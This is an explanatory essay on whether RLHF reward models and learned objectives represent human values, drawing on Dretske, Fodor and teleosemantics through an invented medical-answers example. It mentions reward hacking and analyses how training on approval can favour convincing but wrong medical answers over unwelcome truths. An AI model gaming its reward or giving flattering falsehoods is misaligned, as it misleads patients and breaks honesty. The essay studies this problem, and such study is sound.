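# Whether and how reward models and learned objectives can be about human values

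## Reward models, learned objectives and the question of what they are about

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score. Developers fit it to people's judgements about which of two answers is better, then use it to train a second model, which learns to give answers that score well. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through ChatGPT. It is useful when nobody can write down what makes an answer good but people can usually tell which of two answers is better.

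People often say that a reward model has learned human preferences, or even human values. This is a claim about what the model's score is about, and the training process does not obviously support it. The model learns to predict choices that particular people made, mostly for pay and under instructions. If it predicts them well, its score might represent what is good, or what raters like, or it might represent nothing and simply be a useful number. Philosophers have long asked what makes an inner state about one thing rather than another that usually accompanies it, and their competing answers lead to different conclusions about reward models.

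### How choices become a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. Then they collect comparisons between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to get higher scores from the reward model.

For each comparison, the language model writes two or more answers to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) note in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that employers generally give raters detailed instructions on which styles or values to favour. In some interfaces, raters also record how much better the preferred answer is, but most developers discard this and keep only which answer was chosen and which was rejected. Meta used the strength of preference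 in training its Llama 2 models but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing benefit.

To get from choices to scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

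If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being the one a rater prefers. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons alone do not determine how scores on different prompts relate. The score therefore has no natural zero above which an answer counts as good rather than just better than the other answer.

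The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small addition. By the end of a text the network has computed a long list of numbers, its final hidden state, and a single linear layer turns that list into the score. For each recorded pair the training loss is

loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice. If the chosen answer leads by 3, the loss is about 0.05; if it trails by 3, the loss is about 3.05. Training adjusts the network's weights until the average loss is low, which amounts to making the recorded choices as probable as possible. Quality, truth and value appear nowhere in this expression. It contains two scores and the fact of which answer the rater chose.

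The formula is also an assumption about how people choose, and it may be false. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) surveys several alternatives. In one of them, people compare courses of action by how far each fell short of the best one available, not by how much reward each collected. A score learned by fitting that formula to the same clicks measures a different quantity. So even the modest claim that the score measures "the strength of preference" depends on a psychological theory that the clicks do not establish.

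The next step is to train the policy, the model that will answer users. It writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy's weights so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the rest less likely. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the starting model, because a reward model is reliable mainly on text like the text that raters saw. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the penalty slows learning and that some recent developers have dropped it where a fixed rule supplies the reward. The paper uses the term "reward hacking" for cases where a policy gets high scores in a way its designers did not want.

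### Judges, rubrics and tests

Human choices are now one of several sources of reward. The oldest substitute is an AI judge. A developer gives a language model the answers and instructions for judging them, then uses its verdict in place of a human's. Much of the appeal is the lower cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, the judge picks the answer that better fits a written principle, and training then proceeds as before. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says human data are noisy but not very biased, while AI verdicts are consistent but systematically biased.

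Rubrics, which spread through 2025 and 2026, divide the assessment of an answer into separate criteria. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. It includes hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and looser principles (the writing should stimulate curiosity). *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes an approach in which a judge assesses each criterion and a formula combines the results into one number, so the reward depends heavily on the judge. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports that one component typically writes the criteria and another applies them, and that judges that only read an answer can struggle to verify even mechanical requirements.

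Some tasks can be scored without a judge, by running a program's unit tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Such verifiable rewards need a clear ground truth, as *RubricHub* (2026) observes, so they can't be used for most of what people ask a chatbot. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), preference models apply broadly but are opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check. The same paper takes recent technical reports as a sign that developers use rubrics, AI judges and programmatic checks together in large-scale training.

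These changes shift the question of what a reward is about but don't settle it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a judge trained to match the median verdict of several frontier models. Its outputs might be about the quality of an answer, or about the verdict those models would have given. Similarly, passing a unit test is good evidence that a program does what the user needed, but a program can pass without doing so.

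### Content, reference and error

A thermostat can illustrate the vocabulary. Its sensor is at a certain voltage when the room is at 17 degrees, and its dial points to 20. The voltage and the dial's position are vehicles, which are physical states that have content. In a neural network, the vehicle may be a score or a direction in the space of the network's internal activations. Content is what a state is about, in a sense that allows the state to be correct or mistaken, or satisfied or unsatisfied. We would ordinarily say that the content of the voltage is that the room is at 17 degrees. To have that content, the voltage must refer to the room and to temperature. Reference is the relation between a representation and the thing or property in the world that it picks out.

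The thermostat's sensor has indicative content, which represents how things are, as a belief does, while the dial has imperative content, which specifies what to bring about, as a desire does. If the dial is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, the setting is unsatisfied rather than mistaken, and the boiler's function is to heat the room to match it.

Suppose someone mounts the sensor just above a radiator, and it reads 24 degrees while the room is at 17. The householder will call the reading wrong. This is misrepresentation, which occurs when a state is wrong about the thing it represents. But the voltage closely tracks the temperature of the air directly around the sensor, so a visitor could argue that it represents that air correctly and doesn't represent the room at all. The wiring and the physics are the same under both descriptions, but the reading is an error only under the householder's.

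The fact that the voltage carries information about the room does not settle what the voltage represents. A state carries information about a condition if it makes that condition more probable, and the voltage does this for the room, the air near the radiator, whether the boiler is running and the time of year. A theory of content has to pick out the one thing a state represents from everything it carries information about, while allowing that the state can misrepresent it. The householder can at least appeal to what the manufacturer built the thermostat to do. It is less clear what one can appeal to for a network whose internal states nobody designed.

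### Where in the system the content might be

At least three things in these systems could be about human values, and whether one of them is need not determine whether the others are.

The most obvious candidate for something that is about human values is the reward model's score, along with the hidden states from which the network computes it. Practitioners describe the score in two ways, sometimes in the same book. Lambert describes it as the relative likelihood that a rater chooses the text, and elsewhere as the answer to the question "How good is this whole answer?" If the model fits well, the first description is true almost by construction, but the second needs a further argument. It is also unclear whether the score's content is indicative or imperative. The score serves as a prediction while developers fit the reward model, but during the policy's training it works more like an instruction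 to produce more of some outputs and fewer of others.

A learned objective, unlike a reward model, is a state inside the trained policy that steers its choices towards some outcome. Training changes the policy's weights in whatever direction raised the reward model's score, without copying the reward model into the policy. The result could be a single inner objective or a set of habits with no objective behind them. If there is an objective, its content is imperative and is not guaranteed to match the content of the score. For example, a policy could in principle come to aim at accurate answers under a reward model that represents only approval, or the reverse.

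A language model also acquires a concept of "good" from human writing, before any human rates its outputs. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that language models appear to learn how words relate to one another by imitating human text, and so may approximate the meaning of many evaluative words. They also stress that the models remain limited at reasoning with complex concepts. Reward models and policies both begin as language models, so both may contain this concept of "good", but it may not affect the reward model's score or what the policy does. For example, a reward model could have a usable concept of honesty but produce scores that depend mostly on other things.

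### From the click to the good

Suppose that the score is about something. The candidates, in order of their distance from the data, are these:

1. The recorded click: that a rater selected this answer in this interface.
2. The rater's approval, meaning a favourable verdict on the answer.
3. What the rater believes to be good.
4. What people would endorse on reflection, knowing the facts and having time to think.
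5. What is good, whether or not anybody would endorse it.

What a rater clicks on, what they approve of, what they believe is better, what they would endorse on reflection and what is good can all differ. A tired rater can click on the answer they liked less, and the layout of the choices on the screen can change which one they pick. Approval can differ from belief when raters work under instructions. Lambert and colleagues ask whether professional raters who are given a prescribed set of preferences follow the instructions or their own values, and a rater who follows the instructions may approve of an answer they privately think worse. Belief differs from reflective endorsement whenever a rater has the facts wrong. Some moral philosophers hold that what people would endorse on ideal reflection is the same as what is good, while others disagree because even careful reflection might end in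 error.

Technical work often proceeds as if it were already settled which of these the score is about. Ackermann and colleagues, whose setup is typical, assume a "true reward" that nobody can observe and treat trained reward models, fixed rules and AI judges as proxies for it. In their equations, the true reward both produces the raters' choices, through the Bradley-Terry formula, and defines the behaviour that the developers want. This is a reasonable idealisation for deriving results about optimisation. But if raters sometimes approve of things that are not good, no single quantity can do both, and calling the score a proxy assumes a target that the mathematics doesn't identify.

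Lambert, Gilbert and Zick are more guarded. They choose the name "reward model" because developers use the model as a target for optimisation, and they deliberately avoid presenting it as an accurate representation of human values. That caution seems right as a default, but it leaves the question open, because a target can also represent something, as a thermostat's dial does.

### Which human values

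Someone who chose the last item on the list would still have to explain what "human values" means. Part of the difficulty is that "value" means a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning but something like a principle in ethics. Lambert notes that papers on RLHF do not always distinguish the two.

A deeper problem is that people value things in several ways at once. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin considers the proposal that AI agents should learn what people value and derive their objectives from it, and asks which kind of valuing is meant. People have dispositions to choose, and they have evaluative attitudes such as desires, intentions, beliefs about what is worthwhile and comparative judgements. Their brains may also contain representations of the worth of actions and outcomes that never reach awareness, and they have dispositions to treat certain stimuli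 as valuable, including dispositions to take pleasure in them. A smoker who lights a cigarette has chosen to smoke, but may want not to want the cigarette and may judge that smoking is a mistake overall. An AI agent would reach different conclusions about what the smoker values depending on which of these it learned from.

Butlin examines one candidate at length, the human reward function, by which he means a person's innate disposition to treat stimuli as having value for the purposes of learning. Food and some kinds of company count as positive, for example, and injury as negative. This function is unrelated to a reward model's score, despite the shared word. It doesn't include a taste for books or for a particular friend, because people have to learn those. The argument for taking it as the target is that it looks fundamental, because a person's other values develop from it in ways that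 depend on circumstance. A life that scored highly on it would plausibly include enough to eat, good relationships and little physical suffering. If making progress in learning is itself rewarding, as some researchers have proposed, such a life would also include knowledge and skill.

Butlin raises three difficulties for this. First, the standard theory treats reward as an input to the agent, whereas people generate their own reward signals inside the brain, which suggests that direct brain stimulation could produce a high-reward life. Second, if pleasure is reward, then life in Robert Nozick's Experience Machine, an imagined device that feeds its user pleasant illusions, would also score highly, and many philosophers judge that such a life would not be good. Third, people seem to learn values through more than one system. If those systems use different reward functions, a person has no single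 reward function, and the whole framework may fit human psychology badly. Butlin's test for any target is whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. This test concerns what developers ought to aim at and does not settle what an existing score is about, but it shows that a phrase like "the model learned our values" leaves a lot unspecified.

A rater's click most directly expresses a choice, or perhaps a comparative judgement. Economists and engineers call this a preference, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out most of the content of values. They first point out that "preference" may mean a disposition to choose one option, a greater liking for it, or a judgement in its favour with everything considered. These senses share only the idea that one option ranks above another. People reason with concepts such as health, humour and honesty,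 which philosophers call thick because they both describe and evaluate. To judge whether an action was helpful, for instance, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action got them closer to it.

On their account, people construct preferences from such concepts. They evaluate the options under several concepts and weigh the evaluations against one another as far as they can before deciding. A recorded preference shows what the person chose but not why, so it is hard to tell how they would want the judgement extended to a new case. For example, two raters may both prefer the shorter of two answers, one because it was clearer and the other because it left out a false claim, and the data will look identical.

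Sometimes people cannot weigh their values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may prefer neither option and yet not regard them as equal. The Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent this, because it gives every pair of answers a difference in score, so a refusal to rank comes out as something close to a tie. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that reward and utility functions are useful because they are compact, and that they can serve as approximations. Their argument is against identifying values with preferences. It is a separate and partly mathematical question whether a network could still recover people's reasons, as latent variables that explain many preferences.

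### The medical-answers case

In an invented example, a company trains a reward model on answers to patients' medical questions. Some true answers are welcome, but others are not, such as the news that a favourite supplement does nothing. Some false answers are convincing, and others are clumsy. Raters approve or reject each answer without being able to check the medical claims.

| Kind of answer | Share of all answers | How often raters approve | Fitted score |
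|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and welcome | 40% | 95% | 2.94 |
| Accurate but unwelcome | 20% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Wrong but convincing | 10% | 90% | 2.20 |
| Wrong and clumsy | 30% | 10% | −2.20 |

The scores follow from the approval rates. Suppose that a rater judges two answers independently, and that the company records a preference only when the rater approves exactly one of them. If p_A and p_B are the rates of approval, then among the recorded pairs A wins with probability

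p_A(1 − p_B) / [p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A)]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B) gives o_A / (o_A + o_B), where o = p / (1 − p) is the odds of approval. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the odds of approval as the hidden strength and their logarithm as the score. The company could add the same constant to all four scores, but the table uses the choice that makes them equal to the log-odds. A convincing error has odds of 9 to 1 and an unwelcome truth has odds of 1.5 to 1, so the error wins 86% of the time (9 / 10.5).

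These scores aren't a fitting error, because training would settle on them even with unlimited data and a network that could tell the four kinds of answer apart perfectly. Hiring more raters of the same sort would only make the 86% estimate more precise. The problem also isn't limited to answers a policy would rarely give. Accurate and welcome answers score highest, so on most questions training pushes the policy toward good answers. But when the truth is bad news, no accurate answer is welcome, and the highest-scoring answer left is a convincing error.

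The candidates on the list also differ in the two middle rows. Raters who approve of a convincing error believe that it is a good answer, so the score matches their approval and their belief, but not what they would endorse if they knew the facts. Some raters who reject an unwelcome truth may doubt it, while others may half know that it is right and dislike it anyway, in which case the score matches their approval but not their belief.

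Whether the reward model has made a mistake depends on what its score is about. If the score is about accuracy, the model does fairly well. Across all pairs of one accurate and one wrong answer, it scores the accurate answer higher in 11 cases out of 12. In the twelfth, the accurate answer is unwelcome and the wrong one is convincing, and the model misrepresents their accuracy. If the score is about approval, the model has made no mistake anywhere in the table, and the harm to patients comes from the company's decision to train a policy on approval. Someone who takes the score to be imperative will reject both descriptions. On that view, a high score for a convincing error is an instruction to produce more of them, and the policy can fail to satisfy an instruction, but the instruction cannot be false.

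The figures in the table would be the same whichever of these descriptions is correct, so the choice between them has to depend on facts the table leaves out, such as what causes the score, what training selected it to do, where the network's concepts came from, or how the rest of the system uses the score.

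## Causal and informational accounts: content is what a state carries information about

One way to decide whether a score is about accuracy or about approval is to ask what causes it. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses this example to show why philosophers who had tried to explain representation by resemblance turned to causes instead. On the simplest causal theory, a state in someone's head is about dogs because dogs cause it, much as the rings in a stump indicate the tree's age because each year of growth adds one. A high score would then be about accuracy if accurate answers reliably cause high scores.

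### Dretske's definition

Fred Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* replaced this rough idea with a definition in terms of probability, which Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F, given r and k) = 1, while P(s is F, given k alone) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if, given the reading, there is certain to be some.

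Dretske has two reasons for his strict requirement of certainty. Suppose 90% were enough. A signal could then carry the information that an answer is accurate (at 91%) and the information that it is polite (at 91%), but not that it is both, because the probability of both together may be lower than 90%. A threshold of 90% would also violate what Dretske calls the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. With two links of 91% each, the whole chain can fall below 90%, so the information is lost even though each link passed it on. This matters for a reward model because it is at the end of a long chain of this kind. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought that requiring a probability of 1 was a mistake, but not one fatal to Dretske's plan.

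Dretske answers the objection that nothing is ever certain by arguing that we always hold some conditions fixed when we ask what an instrument's reading shows. A voltmeter's spring could weaken, but we ignore that possibility when we describe what the needle indicates. He also requires the dependence to be lawful. A thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in, but not about a room next door that happens to be equally warm. If the accurate answers in one company's data happened to use British spelling, a score that responded to spelling would match accuracy in those data without carrying information about accuracy.

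For Dretske, much of the appeal of information is that a signal can carry it without anyone interpreting the signal. Light from a distant star carries information about the star's chemistry whether or not there are astronomers. If information existed only where somebody interpreted a signal, it couldn't help explain how minds come to interpret anything. This independence from interpreters is also attractive for reward models. A company doesn't make a model's output a quality score by calling it one. A score could also be about accuracy even if none of the raters could check accuracy, as long as it depended on accuracy in the right way.

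The account also fits the way researchers study networks. In probing, they train a small separate classifier to predict some fact from a network's internal activations. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that a successful probe is good evidence of representation on an informational theory. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. Probes predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. But the probe might be reconstructing the board from a record of the moves, which the network itself never uses in that way. To check, researchers edit the activations and see whether the network's next moves change to fit the edited board. They could test a reward model in the same way, by probing its hidden state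 for whether a medical answer is accurate, editing that state and seeing whether the score changes.

### How much the score carries about accuracy

In the medical-answers case, 60% of all answers are accurate. Among the answers that a rater approves, 81% are accurate (0.50 / 0.62), and among those that a rater rejects, 26% are. Information theory measures the change in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. If a proportion p of answers is accurate, the uncertainty about whether a given answer is accurate is

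−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The uncertainty is 0.971 bits before anyone rates the answer and averages 0.755 bits afterwards, so a single rating removes about 0.22 bits on average.

The score does much better, carrying all 0.97 bits. Each of the four kinds of answer has a different score, so anyone with the table could use the score to identify the kind of answer and know for certain whether it was accurate. This works even though the company fitted the score to noisy individual verdicts, because the score reflects how often raters approve of each kind of answer, and those four rates all differ.

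On Dretske's definition, a single approval doesn't carry the information that an answer is accurate, because it makes accuracy only 81% likely, not certain. A score of 0.41 does carry that information, but the higher score of 2.20 carries the information that the answer is wrong. From the highest score to the lowest, the chance that the answer is accurate is 100%, 0%, 100% and 0%. Training pushes the policy towards higher scores regardless of what information they carry, so it favours convincing errors, which score 2.20, over unwelcome truths, which score 0.41.

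So a score can carry complete information about accuracy without being a score *for* accuracy. It can even become a better measure of accuracy while carrying less information about it. Suppose the raters became more tolerant of bad news and approved 90% of unwelcome truths instead of 60%. Unwelcome truths would then score 2.20, the same as convincing errors. The score would measure accuracy better, because no wrong answer would outscore an accurate one any more. But it would carry only about 0.70 bits of information about accuracy, because an answer that scored 2.20 could be either an unwelcome truth or a convincing error.

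Dretske says that communication theory measures how much information signals carry on average, whereas content belongs to particular signals and can't be averaged. The 0.97 bits are a reason to think that the reward model is related to accuracy, but they don't make accuracy the content of its score.

### Accurate, or accurate or convincing?

Content also has to allow for mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, many philosophers regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representation. Dretske's definition of information rules mistakes out, because a signal can carry the information that an answer is accurate only if the answer is accurate. He accepts this, and compares false information to a decoy duck, which isn't a kind of duck. So content can't simply be the information a state carries at the time.

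Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, turned this into the best-known objection to causal theories. Suppose dogs usually cause a certain state in someone, and a distant fox sometimes causes it too. We would like to say that the state means "dog" and that the person has mistaken the fox for one. But the state correlates even more closely with "dog or distant fox", and if that is what it means, the person has made no mistake. Whenever we describe something as an error, we could instead add its cause to the content and call the state correct. This is called the disjunction problem because the rival content is a disjunction, or "or" statement.

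It applies almost directly to the medical-answers case. If any score above zero counts as high, accurate answers of both kinds get high scores, and so do convincing errors. Given a high score, the chance that the answer is accurate is 86%, but the chance that it is "accurate or convincing" is 100%. On Dretske's strict definition, a high score therefore carries information about the disjunction rather than about accuracy.

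Requiring only that a state make a condition more probable, as in the thermostat example, doesn't help much. Approval raises the probability that an answer is accurate, but it also raises the probability that the answer is a convincing error, from 10% to 15%. Approval would then carry information about both conditions, even though no single answer can meet both.

One could instead compare the candidate contents and choose the one that ranks highest. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, examine eight basic theories that derive content from causes and probabilities alone, and 240 combinations of them. In one of the eight, the content is the candidate that the state makes most probable. Given approval, "accurate or convincing" has a probability of 95% and "accurate" has 81%, so the content would be "accurate or convincing". In another, the content is the candidate that makes the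 state most probable. Accurate answers get approval 83% of the time and convincing errors 90% of the time, so between those two, approval would be about convincing errors. Some of the theories can solve the disjunction problem when the probabilities are suitable, but the probabilities in this example are not.

The same difficulty arises in machine learning research. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, consider the claim that large networks come to represent a single underlying reality, because their activations group inputs in increasingly similar ways. They object that similar patterns of correlation can't explain why a state represents one thing and not another, or what would make that representation an error. They also cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger networks have more chance correlations between activations and any given property. When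 Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, much of the reported similarity disappeared. The same caution seems right when a probe finds "goodness" in a large reward model.

### Where along the chain reference stops

Even with a principled way to exclude convincing errors, an informational account would still have to choose between accuracy and the steps that connect it to the score. An accurate answer leads a rater to believe that it is accurate, the belief leads to approval, the approval leads to a click, and the click goes into the data that shape the reward model. The distance problem is to explain why the score should be about one of these rather than another. Dretske's own example is a doorbell, whose sound carries the information that the bell is ringing and also that somebody is pressing the button. By the xerox principle, information passes along the whole of a chain of perfect links,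 so information alone can't determine which link the score is about.

If the links are imperfect, probability tends to pick out the wrong one. Roche and Sober prove this for most of their theories. Let X be a remote cause, C a nearer one and B the resulting state, and suppose that X affects B only by way of C. Then

P(B given X) − P(B) = [P(C given X) − P(C)] / [1 − P(C)] × [P(B given C) − P(B)]

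As long as X doesn't guarantee C, the fraction is less than 1, so the nearer cause always raises the probability of the state more than the remote one. Suppose the medical raters press the wrong button 2% of the time. An "approve" click then has a probability of 62% overall, 98% if the rater approves and 82% if the answer is accurate. On a theory that assigns content by the strongest connection, the content is therefore approval rather than accuracy, even for excellent raters.

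Only one of the eight theories can avoid this result. It chooses the candidate that the state makes most probable, but it always fails the disjunction problem. None of the 240 combinations solves both problems, and a version based on mutual information, the quantity used in the calculation above, also fails the distance problem. Roche and Sober did find one measure that passes both tests, which compares squares of probabilities. They don't recommend it, and it fails a slightly stricter version of the disjunction test, but they take its existence as a reason not to give up on the approach.

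A reward model also complicates the problem, because the raters are absent when it produces a score. The model computes the score from the text of the answer, so that text is the score's nearest cause, while the raters' beliefs, approval and clicks explain why the network responds to the text as it does. A defender of a causal theory has to say which of these two causal chains matters.

Dretske's later work offers a promising answer. In the chapter *Covariance III*, Cummins describes Dretske's example of a creature that needs oxygen-free water and finds it using an internal magnet and a temperature sensor. Either can trigger the state that makes the creature change direction. That state doesn't reliably correlate with magnetism or with temperature, but it does correlate with the direction of oxygen-free water, so Dretske concludes that it represents that direction. A critic could still say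 that it represents "magnetic signal or temperature signal". Dretske replies that if the creature can learn to use new cues, there is no fixed list of signals to put in the disjunction.

A reward model could similarly receive information by several routes. If a company trained it on patients' approval, doctors' checks against the literature and recorded treatment outcomes, accuracy might be the only thing these sources all had in common. That would be a reason to say that the score was about accuracy, though a weaker one if the sources shared a bias, for instance because the doctors also disliked giving bad news. In the medical-answers case, all the information that reaches the score passes through approval.

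### Learning periods and ideal conditions

Dretske first tried to account for error by having learning fix a state's content. While a pupil is learning to recognise dogs, a teacher makes sure that only dogs produce a particular mental state, so the state carries the information that a dog is present. It keeps this content after training, so a fox that later triggers it produces a false belief. Fodor objected that there is no principled line between learning and having learned. He also argued that a fox shown to the pupil just before training ended would have triggered the state too, which suggests that the pupil had learned "dog or fox" rather than "dog".

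Reward models largely escape the objection about where to draw the line, because developers stop training at a definite moment and freeze the weights. The fox example is a worse problem for reward models than for the pupil, because raters approve of convincing errors 90% of the time throughout training, like a teacher who calls foxes dogs from the first day. As Cummins reports it, Dretske's 1981 theory also takes the content of a state to be the most specific information it carries. Among the candidates in the table, a score of 2.20 would then mean "wrong but convincing", and the score would always be correct.

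Dretske and Fodor can't settle what the score is about by appealing to what the company was trying to teach, because they want to explain content without assuming that somebody already has intentions. Someone with more modest aims could say that the score is about accuracy by convention, as the sign % is about percentages. But that would explain only how people use the score, not what the network had learned.

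Another repair defines a state's content as whatever would cause it under ideal conditions. In good light and at close range, only dogs cause the "dog" state, so its content is dogs, and it is in error when the distant fox causes it. For medical answers, ideal conditions might mean raters with medical training, plenty of time and access to the literature. Such raters would reject most answers that are convincing but wrong.

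It is difficult to say which conditions are ideal without already knowing what the state is about. If the score is supposed to be about accuracy, the ideal rater is a careful doctor, but if it is supposed to be about reassurance, the ideal rater is an anxious patient. Reward models also raise a difficulty of their own. A person who confuses foxes with dogs in poor light can tell them apart with the same brain when the light improves, but improving the raters does nothing to a reward model that the company has already trained. The company would have to train another one, and it isn't clear why the second model's scores should determine what the first model's scores are about.

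A defender could reply by testing the existing network under better conditions. The company might put the relevant passage from a medical textbook in front of each answer before the network scores it. If convincing errors then lost their high scores while unwelcome truths kept or improved theirs, it would be reasonable to describe the earlier scores as mistakes made for lack of evidence. If the scores didn't change, this defence would fail. The defender would still have to justify calling the textbook condition ideal, but the test at least concerns the network whose content is in question.

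### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution relies on how the causal connections depend on one another. Foxes cause the "dog" state only because dogs do and foxes look like dogs. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but if the person learned to recognise foxes, dogs would still cause it. The connection with foxes depends on the connection with dogs and not the other way round, so the state means "dog". More exactly, a state means X if it is a law that Xs cause it, and if anything else that causes it does so only because Xs do, but not vice versa. The dependence in question is among the laws as they are now, however they arose.

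Convincing errors look like a good case for this theory. Presumably an error is convincing because it resembles a correct answer, with the same confident tone and plausible detail. People trust these features because they often accompany correct answers. If people had never approved of accurate answers, they might not have approved of the imitations either.

In training, however, the dependence seems to run the other way. Accuracy affects the score only because raters tend to approve of accurate answers. Suppose the company had shuffled the approvals at random before training. The score would then have followed neither approval nor accuracy. Now suppose the raters had approved of whatever sounded kind, regardless of accuracy. The score would still have followed approval, but not accuracy. The score's connection to accuracy therefore depends on its connection to approval, and not the reverse,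 so by Fodor's test the score means approval.

Fodor's reply is that only the present laws count. Approval shaped the network, but no approval occurs when the frozen network scores an answer, so its training history is irrelevant and only how it now gets from the text to the score matters. Suppose the network forms an internal estimate of whether the answer is medically correct, the score depends on this estimate, and convincing errors score well because the estimate wrongly counts them as correct. If the estimate stopped affecting the score, accurate answers and convincing errors would both lose their advantage. If the network learned to detect the errors, only the errors would lose their advantage. This is the pattern Fodor requires, and researchers could look for it with the kind of editing they used on Othello-GPT.

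Cummins, in his chapter on Fodor, *Covariance II*, gives a reason to doubt that they would find this asymmetry. In his version, mice and shrews both look "mousey", and this look causes the "mouse" state. If the look no longer caused the state, both mice and shrews would lose their connection to it. But if mice stopped looking mousey, shrews would still cause the state. The asymmetry appears only if one breaks the connection for mice in the first way and the connection for shrews in a different way. Likewise, if a reward model responds to a confident and well-organised style, accurate answers and convincing errors both get their scores through that style, and neither depends on the other.

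Networks also make an older objection to Fodor more pressing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adams and Aizawa pointed out that a well-placed electrode could trigger almost any brain state, including one that means "dog", even if dogs could not trigger it. Fodor's conditions forbid a cause that is independent of dogs in this way. Electrodes are rare in ordinary brains, but an engineer can raise a reward model's score at any time by adding numbers to its activations.

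The medical-answers case is even harder for Fodor's reply, because the network can distinguish all four kinds of answer perfectly. It gives convincing errors 2.20 because raters approve of them, and unwelcome truths 0.41 because raters often don't. A cruder network might confuse convincing errors with accurate answers, and Fodor could then say that its high scores mean "accurate" and are sometimes mistaken. This becomes less plausible as the network gets better at distinguishing the two, unless the errors' scores also fall.

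The informational account seems to work better for the hidden state than for the score. To give unwelcome truths and convincing errors different scores, the network has to distinguish them internally, so its activations may well carry information about accuracy even if the score is about approval. But the same activations will also carry information about tone, length and much else. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that no causal theorist has found a generally accepted way to separate the causes that determine content from those that don't. By 1986 Dretske was appealing to what a state has the function of indicating, which allows for error because a state can fail to perform its function.

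## Teleosemantic accounts: content is what training selected a state to track

Teleosemantic theories, including Dretske's later one, explain a state's content by its function. Roughly, a state is about whatever evolution, learning or training favoured it for tracking. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function, because ancestral hearts kept animals alive by pumping, which is why animals still have hearts. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has this function, so it is failing and not just unusual. Similarly, a state is mistaken when it occurs without the thing it was favoured for tracking.

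The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that these functions are descriptive. Saying that a state is supposed to track flies describes its history and doesn't imply that anyone ought to want it to track them. If a reward model were supposed to track accuracy in this sense, a high score for a convincing error would be a mistake even if everyone at the company was happy with the score.

The selection history doesn't have to be evolutionary. Dretske appealed to conditioning, and some philosophers think it is enough that certain states persist because of what they do while others disappear. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss, seems to be another case. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a configuration of weights has the function it performs in lowering the loss. They also point out that mutations are random, whereas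 gradient descent's changes are not. This difference doesn't seem to matter, because a heart gets its function from why hearts persisted rather than how they first arose.

Persisting because of an effect isn't quite enough to make that effect a function. Larry Wright, who gave an early account of such functions, concedes a counterexample. A man grips a live electric pole and the current keeps him from letting go. His grip persists because it lets the current through, but nobody would call that its function. Wright now adds that the effect must be a benefit. It is hard to say what benefits a network, since a lower loss only means that training changes it less.

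### Frog food or small dark things

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving that crosses its field of view, including a black pellet. The frog has made a mistake about the pellet if its visual state means "food", but not if the state means "something small, dark and moving". This is the disjunction problem again, and selection seems to help with it, because snapping at pellets has never provided frogs with food.

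But suppose that almost everything small, dark and moving in the ancestral pond was food. Frogs that responded to such things got fed, so evolution favoured the detector whether we describe it as detecting food or as detecting small, dark, moving things. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), note that some philosophers doubt whether behaviour and evolutionary history are enough to give a representation determinate content.

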